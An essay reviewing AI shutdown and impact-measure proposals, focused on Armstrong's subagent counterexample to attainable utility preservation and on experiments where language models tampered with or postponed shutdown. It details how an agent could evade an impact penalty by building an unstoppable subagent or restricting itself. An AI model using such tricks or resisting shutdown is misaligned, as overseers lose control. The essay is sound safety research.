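The robot goes around the machinery. A penalty on losses alone would have let it take over the factory, because that only increases what it can do. Turner and colleagues penalized the absolute change, gains as well as losses, mainly because a penalty on losses alone, as in relative reachability, also doesn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown.

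Turner later gave a broader argument for penalising gains in power. He conjectured that badly specified goals tend to end in catastrophe because power helps with almost any goal. If so, an agent that gains no power would cause no catastrophe, even if nobody explained human values to it. He accepted that such an agent couldn't protect the world from other dangerous AIs on its own, since that would also take power.

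### Tests in five small grids

*Conservative Agency* tested the penalty in five small grids, each with one possible side effect. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and the researchers deducted 2 points from a hidden score if the side effect occurred. The main agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid and had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals.

| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves off switch working | Leaves rescued vase alone | Lets a pallet reach someone |
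| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full penalty, with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full penalty, without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty on losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent without planning failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and each step counts for 0.996 as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now makes that goal worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling the switch makes it worth 249. The measured change is only 1, even though the agent will be switched off if it keeps doing nothing. The planning agent compared futures in which it went on doing nothing, so it measured the full difference.

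The comparison with relative reachability favours attainable utility preservation less than it appears to. The researchers tested a version of relative reachability that compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, and that penalises only losses. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalised gains. The results therefore support those two design choices more than they support measuring goals instead of states. In the crate test, as few as five random goals were enough, which does support the idea that abilities are connected.

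### A larger test

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The earlier grids came from a few fixed designs, each with one immediate side effect (Turner, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). SafeLife generates its levels at random, and a small disturbance can spread through them over time.

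The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green patterns did not affect its reward, so the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those patterns. A neural network learned to compress the agent's view of the game into one number, which served as the reward for its single auxiliary goal, so nobody chose that goal by hand. Training took about five million steps, or six million for one task, including the steps spent learning the auxiliary goal. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

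| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

With a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects in two of the static tasks but also earned less reward. In the task with random yellow cells, this penalty usually stopped the agent from earning any reward.

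Some of these results are hard to explain. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although more goals had helped in the small grids. The penalty sometimes raised the task reward, so Turner and colleagues suspected that it was also helping the agent learn. They also evaluated the agents on the same levels used for training. The experiment still shows that the penalty can reduce damage in a fairly complicated world without anyone listing the kinds of damage to avoid. But neither this experiment nor the small grids gave the agent materials for building another agent.

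### Armstrong's subagent

The penalty depends on what the agent itself could achieve and leaves out what other machines could achieve, including any the agent builds. Armstrong used this gap to construct a counterexample in early 2020 and explained it with pictures in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

His main example uses the baseline of inaction from the start and, to begin with, penalises only gains. With a reward that loses 10% of its value for each step of delay, it works as follows:

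1. A robot called A earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its one auxiliary goal pays 1 the first time any robot reaches a red button.
2. A starts eight steps from the red button, so the auxiliary goal is worth 0.9^8 = 0.43. It would stay at 0.43 if A did nothing.
3. A short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one. One step away from red, the auxiliary goal would be worth 0.9, so A would incur a penalty for a gain of 0.47. If λ is high, A takes a long winding corridor instead.
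4. A can also assemble three parts lying beside it into a subagent, SA. It programs SA to walk to the blue button and ignore all orders, and only then attaches the legs.
5. SA walks down the short corridor. When it is one step from the red button, A is still eight steps away, so A's attainable utility is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero.
6. SA presses the blue button, and A gets the reward.

Building SA is worthwhile if it takes fewer steps than the short corridor saves. SA has to ignore orders, because if A could order it south onto the red button, A's attainable utility would rise to 0.9. The agent in the 2015 counterexample built machinery nobody could stop because that saved a little effort, whereas A gives up control over SA because that removes the penalty.

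This baseline still constrains SA somewhat. If the red button blocked the short corridor, A could get the auxiliary reward by waiting for SA to cross the button, so A's attainable utility would rise as SA approached. The penalty was meant to stop A from becoming able to press the red button, but with SA in place it only discourages the two robots from actually pressing it. Armstrong compares this weaker rule to his "twenty billion questions" proposal, which penalised actual changes.

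Even that rule disappears under the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. A programs SA to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. Because SA is idle for those two turns, it can't help or hinder A on A's way to the red button, so switching SA on changes nothing that the penalty measures. From then on, A does nothing, which is also the baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever SA does.

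Comparing longer simulated futures helps somewhat. If the simulation assumes that A keeps doing nothing, it matches what A really does, so SA can't behave well only in the simulation and has to respect the weaker rule. But if the simulation assumes some other behaviour, SA can preserve A's attainable utility for as long as A behaves that way, and act without that restriction once A does anything else.

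Armstrong's *Appendix* shows how much power a subagent can gain this way. A robot walks along a corridor lined with teleporters, and any robot that reaches one can then go anywhere. The penalty makes the robot zigzag, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. If it can build a subagent, the subagent goes straight to a teleporter and from there to the goal. Armstrong explained in the comments that the subagent can have the same goal as its builder, including the penalty, because the penalty still refers to the builder's abilities.

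An obvious fix is to include subagents' abilities in the calculation, but designers would first have to define a subagent. To illustrate the difficulty, Armstrong imagines that A sends a boulder instead of a robot rolling past the red button. Momentum prevents the boulder from turning towards the button, just as SA's program prevents SA from turning.

The loophole also works without a second object. If A can lock its steering so that it can only walk straight ahead, it can take the short corridor itself, because it has lost the ability to turn towards the red button. Armstrong concludes that an agent can evade any penalty based on its possible future actions by restricting those actions.

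### Losing power and gaining power

A penalty that limits losses of ability still works when the robot has a subagent, because the two together can always do at least as much as the robot alone. If the robot has lost no ability compared with the baseline, neither has the pair. A limit on gains no longer holds, because the pair may be able to do far more than the robot alone.

Armstrong illustrates this with a subagent, SA, that has no legs. If A gives its legs to SA, A can no longer reach the red button, and the value of the auxiliary goal falls to 0. The penalty for losing power then applies, unless SA will carry out A's orders.

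The full penalty applies to both increases and decreases in attainable utility, so A needs a subagent that obeys A just enough. Suppose A could originally have reached the red button in eight steps. SA could promise to go there if asked, but to take exactly eight steps to get there. A's attainable utility then stays the same, and A never asks. Armstrong compares this to someone who carries little cash but keeps a bank card.

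He summarised the results for three measures under the baseline of inaction from the start:

| Measure | Can the agent build the subagent? | Does this neutralise the penalty? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Mostly |

Under the stepwise baseline, Armstrong's answer to the second question is yes for all three kinds of penalty. Relative reachability does better in the table because it was meant only to stop an agent from losing options. A version that also penalised gains would share the weakness of attainable utility. He remarked that, for a low-impact agent, it would have been better for the limit on gains to survive and the limit on losses to fail.

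The word "probably" reflects a gap in the argument. With many auxiliary goals, SA would have to keep A's ability to pursue every one of them near its baseline at the same time, and Armstrong proved only that this is possible in certain cases. He replied that a superintelligent agent would have many more ways of doing this than he had. SA also doesn't need to bring the penalty to zero, because A will build SA if that incurs a lower penalty than doing the work itself.

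### Turner's revised formula

Turner welcomed the counterexample in a comment on *Appendix*. He agreed that an agent could make the formal measure of its power stop matching its actual power, and called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". But he thought the fault lay in the formula's design. The idea of penalising an agent for gaining power seemed sound to him, and easier to define than human values.

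Three days after Armstrong's illustrated post, Turner published a revised penalty:

λ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, ∅))

V is the attainable utility of the agent's own task, and Q(now, ∅) is what remains of it if the agent first does nothing for one step. The new penalty differs from the old one in four ways:

- **The agent's own task replaces the auxiliary goals.** Agents mostly gain power in order to do their own task better, so Turner measured that directly.
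- **Immediate reward doesn't count.** Otherwise the agent would incur a penalty simply for doing its job.
- **The penalty is divided by what one step of inaction loses.** This keeps it from vanishing when the agent is already so capable that its prospects barely change.
- **Only increases count.** An agent that chooses a cautious plan may do its task less well, and Turner didn't want to discourage that.

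In the off-switch grid, an agent that did no planning disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less under the original formula, but only when λ was 0.125 or less under the revised one.

### Does the revision close the loophole?

Under the old formula, A could build a machine that held it back whenever it pursued an auxiliary goal, much like the detector in Holtman's factory. Using the agent's own task in the formula rules out this trick, because the machine would have to hold A back from the task it is trying to do.

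But this argument assumes that A has to do the task itself. If SA does it, A can do nothing, and the new formula still compares doing nothing with doing nothing. Turner asked why A would build SA, since getting closer to a powerful helper should raise V and trigger the penalty. He then published Armstrong's answer from a private exchange, which drew on a point first made by a reader called Ofer.

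Suppose an agent A needs five turns to build a subagent SA, which then needs ten turns to do the task. A programs SA to hold A back for one turn before starting the task if A finishes building on time, and to start at once if A finishes a turn late. The task then takes 5 + 1 + 10 = 16 turns if A keeps building, or 6 + 10 = 16 turns if A pauses for a turn. The attainable utility V is the same either way, so building incurs no penalty.

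The division in the new formula complicates this, because Turner's design makes the agent do nothing whenever doing nothing is best for the task. An exact tie could therefore halt the construction. A longer delay avoids this. Suppose A can walk to its button in 12 steps, its reward loses 10% of its value per step, and λ is 0.1. The reward is worth 0.9^12 ≈ 0.28, but the penalties for walking there, about 0.11 per step, total about 0.76.

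A instead builds SA in five turns and programs it to wait three turns before its ten-turn journey. Until SA is running, A's own walk remains the quickest route to the reward, so a turn of building has the same effect on V as a turn of doing nothing. A therefore incurs no penalty and gets a reward worth 0.9^18 = 0.15, so it builds SA even though this delays the reward by six turns.

The other changes don't help either. Ignoring immediate reward has no effect on a reward that SA earns while A does nothing, and Hubinger pointed out that this change is safe only if grabbing the largest immediate reward is safe. Penalising only increases in attainable utility removes the limit on decreases, which still worked, and leaves only the limit on increases, which a subagent undermines. Turner also suggested that the default action hardly matters and could be chosen at random, but A can take that action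 if it knows what it is.

The loophole also undermines Turner's safeguard for choosing λ, which is to start with a high value and lower it gradually. He proved that designers who do this will get a reasonable plan well before a catastrophic one becomes attractive, provided that catastrophic plans have at least ten times the impact of reasonable ones and the best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than the worst on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan that releases a powerful subagent with almost no measured impact breaks the first assumption, so it could be attractive from the start, when λ is highest.

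A commenter on Turner's work raised a different objection to using the agent's own task. Random auxiliary goals could at least discourage side effects such as broken vases, but the new penalty could not, even in principle. The commenter also wanted evidence that the agent would put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, since it might switch from doing nothing to taking over as λ fell. The formula had been tested only on the off-switch grid, and Turner accepted that it had not been tested thoroughly.

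### What survives of the idea

Turner distinguished the concept, an agent that doesn't gain power, from any formula for it. He thought the concept solved the problem of measuring impact, but said nobody had found a formula that fully captured it. He wrote that critics had often declared the method doomed because of problems that turned out to be fixable design choices. But he conceded that the subagent loophole had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix.

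Armstrong hoped the method could work for superintelligent agents but expected it wouldn't. He felt that all impact measures failed for the same reason, though he couldn't say exactly what it was. He was surprised that the limit on losing power had held up.

The concept also depends on what counts as a gain. One commenter noted that an agent with perfect foresight in a predictable world never revises its estimate of what it can achieve. If it knows from the start that it can take over the world, doing so doesn't increase its attainable utility. The commenter didn't expect anyone to build a perfect agent, but the example shows that "don't gain power" still needs a definition. Turner's defence would be stronger if he could define the intended quantity so that it distinguishes having an opportunity from using it.

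The later paper *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* borrows the form of the penalty but replaces the agent's attainable utilities with scores from outside reviewers, partly because optimal values for auxiliary goals are hard to compute. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, whereas its own method starts from harm to the people in the agent's care. This difference matters for Armstrong's example because a subagent can leave its builder's abilities unchanged while taking away everyone else's.

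Turner has since added a warning to his post on the revised formula that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as a specification of an AI's goal. He argues that rewards during training shape the circuits inside a system and don't give it a goal to maximise. If he is right, a network trained with the penalty may never look for Armstrong's loophole, but it may also not learn to avoid gaining power.

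## The kinds of reasoning error the failures exposed

The table lists nine of the schemes and a serious failure in each. The last column shows who found it and how long after the proposal.

| Scheme | Claimed effect | Assumption that failed | Counterexample | Found by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility indifference with a single correction (2010) | No reason to influence a measurement | One average stays right as the agent learns | The agent learns which history it is in | Bostrom, before the final version |
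| Utility indifference for a button (2015) | No reason to cause or prevent a press | The agent can't choose which cases end in a press | The coin and the arm | Its proposers, in the same paper |
| Rule based on do() | The same, without managing the news | Removing a press also removes what led to it | People whose button has failed | Taylor, a co-inventor, by 2016 |
| Payment at the press, Holtman's version (2020) | No reason to hurry or delay a press | The world treats the real and the imagined agent alike | A machine that slows only the imagined agent | Holtman, in the same paper |
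| Safe interruptibility (2016) | Interruptions don't bias learning | The agent doesn't plan around its off switch | An AI that foresees its shutdown | Yudkowsky, about 1 year |
| Off-switch game (2016) | An uncertain robot keeps its off switch | The robot's prior and reward are correct | The sign error | Carey, about 1 year |
| Counterfactual oracle (2017) | No reason to manipulate readers | Oracles choose their answers independently | Two oracles that hide the same hostile AI | Armstrong, a co-inventor, about 2 years |
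| Stepwise relative reachability (2018) | No reason to undo a good result | Undoing an effect is always bad | The open door | Its proposers, 2 years |
| Attainable utility preservation (2019) | No reason to gain power | An agent's own abilities measure its power | The subagent | Armstrong, about 1 year |

In five of the nine cases, a proposer of the scheme found the flaw. For the rule based on do(), *Human Control* cites a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor with the words "Two problems" in its title. People found the flaws soon after the schemes were proposed, but few were looking. Armstrong proposed, helped to propose or found the flaw in five of the nine schemes. A newer scheme may have no known counterexample only because fewer people have read it.

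Some mistakes in the table recur in schemes that otherwise have little in common. The table includes only schemes that failed, so it can't show what share of proposals fail.

### Correlation and control

The 2015 formula treats a correlation as a cause. Because of the arm, an unpressed button is a sign that the coin landed heads, and the formula rewards the agent as if the arm had made heads more likely. The same error occurs in the case of the agent that tied its button to an asteroid strike.

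But conditional averages are not always a mistake. The counterfactual oracle also uses one, but the arm trick doesn't work there because a random device chooses which answers to erase. An agent that avoids the mistake by using do() gains nothing from the arm, but it still loses bets to anyone who knows why people press shutdown buttons.

A related mistake is to assume that the agent can't influence some event. Holtman's first formula assumed that nothing in the world could distinguish the real agent from the imagined one. He later thought of a machine that could. The designers of the counterfactual oracle assumed that erasing an answer would keep the oracle from influencing the outcome. But in the bargain between oracles, each oracle's published answer influences the outcome the other is scored on.

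Armstrong's detonator is a useful test of this diagnosis because his agent really can't influence the quantum measurement. That protects the scheme from the arm, but it doesn't give the agent any reason to prepare for an explosion, so the failure to prepare must have another cause.

### Rules about one agent

Attainable utility preservation limits what the agent itself can do but doesn't limit the subagents it builds. Thornley's design has the same gap, because its agent can be neutral about how long it runs and still build a machine that resists shutdown.

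The mistake is broader than forgetting about subagents. The penalty measured the robot's abilities, which the robot could change by restricting itself. Armstrong's robot could therefore also evade the penalty by locking its own steering, without a second machine. A penalty that measures changes in the world is harder to evade this way. Armstrong's "twenty billion questions" penalty applies to a change whoever makes it, so a subagent doesn't neutralise it unless the baseline resets at every step.

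U_S covered the machinery that ignores the shutdown button, but the compensation term cancelled the loss, so the machinery is not another example.

### Losing an incentive that people wanted

The compensation term was meant to make the agent indifferent to whether a press happens, but it also removed the agent's interest in being ready for one. Compensating the agent at the moment of the press has the same side effect, so Bob won't walk an extra minute to pass near the cathedral. The stepwise baseline stopped agents from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, but also from closing a door they had opened.

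*Human Control* lists further losses. An agent with utility indifference has no reason to preserve equipment it would use only during a shutdown, or to make sure that the instructions it receives are correct. In the paper's running example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking as long as possible might open a new window after someone tells it to stop, but it might also steer the conversation so that nobody tells it to stop.

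An agent that follows the rule based on do() avoids some of these losses. It prepares for a shutdown because it gives weight to the case where somebody orders one. It still has no incentive to keep people properly informed, so they may not order a shutdown when they should.

### Narrow theorems and incompatible demands

The arm example shows that the agent can have a reason to interfere with the button, although Theorem 4 of *Corrigibility* seems to rule this out. Press coverage of safe interruptibility made a similar mistake when it treated a result about unbiased learning as proof that agents would accept shutdown. Both proofs were correct, but readers thought they covered more than they did.

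The counterfactual oracle failed differently, because the stated claim was itself too strong. Armstrong and O'Rourke listed the conditions under which they thought the oracle was safe, but the bargain between oracles can occur even when all of those conditions hold, so even careful readers would have been misled.

Narrow theorems can still be useful, because their assumptions show where a design might fail. Holtman found the self-sabotage by questioning an assumption his proof needed.

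Sometimes no formula can have all the properties designers want. Audere proved this for sane pure bets and weak indifference. Soares and colleagues found a conflict between maximising U_N exactly and making an effort to keep subagents stoppable. In both cases, designers have to decide how much of one property to give up for the other.

But a run of failures doesn't prove that a problem is of this kind. Giving each history its own correction fully resolved Bostrom's objection to the single correction and kept everything the first version had offered. Rohin Shah suspects that an impact measure can't be safe, useful and independent of human values all at once, but this remains unproven.

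### Toasters and unblocked strategies

Soares and colleagues used their toaster comparison to argue for removing the reason for bad behaviour instead of penalising the behaviour. For example, an agent with the wrong goal benefits from convincing its programmers that its goal is right, because then they won't change it. A penalty for deception doesn't remove that benefit, so the agent looks for ways around the definition of deception.

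A 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell illustrates how unexpected an optimizer's solutions can be. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. If an AI ranks one plan highest and its designers add a penalty to exclude that plan, the AI may choose the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. The article's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. Suppose the AI values giving everyone opiates at 100, giving everyone stimulants at 95 and improving medical care at 40. If its designers add a penalty of 1,000 for opiates, hoping it will improve medical care, it switches to stimulants.

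Once an impact penalty discouraged the agent from gaining power itself, the agent's next best plan was to build a subagent that had the power instead.

The toaster comparison describes utility indifference less well. The 2015 formula contains no penalty for tampering with the button. It was meant to remove the reason to tamper, as the comparison recommends, but it still failed. Holtman later fixed part of the problem by adding a penalty of 10,000 for losing the ability to do well under U_S. The comparison is a good argument against relying on penalties alone, but it doesn't show that removing an incentive is safe.

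### Checking incentives with a diagram

Causal influence diagrams, which researchers used to analyse counterfactual oracles, also let designers look for bad incentives before they build anything. Everitt and colleagues proved a simple test for an agent that makes one decision. The agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the utility. When such a path exists, at least some choice of numbers for the diagram will create the incentive.

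Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may gain by showing posts that provoke strong emotions and make the user more predictable. They suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, provided the model predicts what the user would click if earlier posts had not influenced them.

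A diagram would have caught several of the failures, provided that its designer included the right parts:

- **The fixed reward:** a path runs from the agent's first action, through the press, to its utility.
- **Later questions to an oracle:** a path runs from a published answer, through the questions people ask next, to the oracle's future score.
- **Holtman's self-sabotage:** a path runs through the machine that inspects the agent to the payment.
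- **The unstoppable machinery:** the agent plans as if nobody will press the button, and in that imagined world no path runs from the machinery's ability to stop on command to the agent's utility. The missing path reveals a missing incentive.

The coin and arm failures are harder to catch. *Human Control* uses the same diagram for utility indifference and the rule based on do(). In that diagram, the agent imagines that its first action has no influence on people's instructions, so both schemes pass the test. But the arm defeats only utility indifference, because the two agents average over different cases, and the diagram's arrows don't show which cases those are.

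A designer could instead draw an arrow for the real influence of a press on the agent's utility. Every indifference scheme would then fail the test, including compensation at the press, because these schemes make two values equal rather than removing an arrow. The arrows also don't reveal Carey's sign error, since they are identical for the faulty AI and the correct one.

Diagrams also don't show the bargain between oracles, in which neither decision causes the other. Nor do they show harm that an agent does as a by-product, because an agent can damage something that has no influence on its utility. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't compare the strength of incentives, requires designers to know the causal relationships, and works poorly when those relationships change over time.

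### Was the agent model the mistake?

Some critics think the basic error was to model agents as expected utility maximisers. In a 2025 exchange about the shutdown problem, they objected that the 2015 paper considers only such agents and gives weak reasons for doing so. Humans, animals, companies and language models regularly behave in ways that expected utility maximisation doesn't predict. One critic added that computation uses physical resources, and an ideal maximiser would need an impossible amount of it. If nobody can build such an agent, we may learn little about real machines from proofs about it.

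Defenders of expected utility replied that it is the best available theory of rational choice and has been useful in economics and game theory. They argued that without it, designers would have even less theory for building a safe agent and would lose the usual means of proving anything about it. They also argued that a very capable system might rewrite itself to avoid trades that leave it worse off, and so come to resemble a maximiser even if it wasn't built as one. The critics answered that the lack of a better theory doesn't make the existing one accurate.

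The worry about proof is partly justified. Thornley's design gives up complete preferences and still comes with theorems, and *Human Control* proves results about an agent's behaviour without assuming that it maximises anything. It considers an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down whenever people ask.
2. It ensures that people ask whenever they would expect to be better off if it shut down.
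3. Shutting it down never leaves people below a neutral level of utility on average, so it can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

The paper proves that such an agent leaves people at or above the neutral level on average, but the proof doesn't show how to build one. The paper's proposed algorithm requires the person's true utility function, and designers who had that could simply build an agent to maximise it.

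Researchers who assume that an agent maximises expected utility can predict what it will do with an option nobody planned for, and the counterexamples depend on such predictions. Some of the predicted failures also occurred in small learning systems. DeepMind's A2C agent learned to disable interruptions, and agents whose impact penalty used a badly chosen baseline took sushi off a conveyor belt. These agents were trained to maximise a single reward, so they resemble the theoretical agent more closely than a language model does. Soares and colleagues thought the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning would quite likely look nothing like theirs.

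### The evidence from language models

The 2025 exchange was also about whether the theory predicts how language models behave. A critic complained that the theory's defenders treat every case of resistance as confirmation but dismiss contrary results by saying that current models are too limited to count.

The main example was an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a list of maths problems. Palisade linked the result to Omohundro's prediction that AIs would resist being turned off. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Neel Nanda's group at Google DeepMind, offered a simpler explanation. The researchers read the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. Clearer instructions had removed the resistance.

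A Palisade researcher replied that unclear instructions don't explain all of the resistance. Some models resisted even after explicit instructions, and resistance increased when the instructions came from the developer instead of the user. But Palisade and Nanda agreed that the behaviour came largely from a drive to finish the task rather than a general desire to survive.

This is fairly close to Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot has no survival instinct either. It is harder to explain with his argument why an instruction so easily removed the resistance in most models, because an agent that cared only about the maths problems would have ignored the instruction.

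Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven models in a way that reduces the ambiguity. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and let the models check a digital signature to confirm who had sent them. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model would read. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

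| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Obeyed a hidden fake request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

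Fable 5 looks disobedient without signatures, but it also ignored almost every fake request. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both real and fake requests. A low rate of resistance may therefore mean only that a model will stop for anyone.

But doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the resistance. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed the signature. In one benchmark test, Kimi K3 verified a request, then postponed the shutdown on the grounds that it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. Such cases fit the explanation that models resist in order to finish their task, although a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its behaviour.

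One defender of the theory had argued that behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged 0.975 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.788 for the developers' sessions, so the developers' sessions were less obviously artificial. The tested models failed to comply in 1.4% of those sessions and 3.6% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2, though differences in the tasks and scoring make the two rates hard to compare.

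The tests also begin only when an operator requests a shutdown, so a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting one would score as fully compliant.
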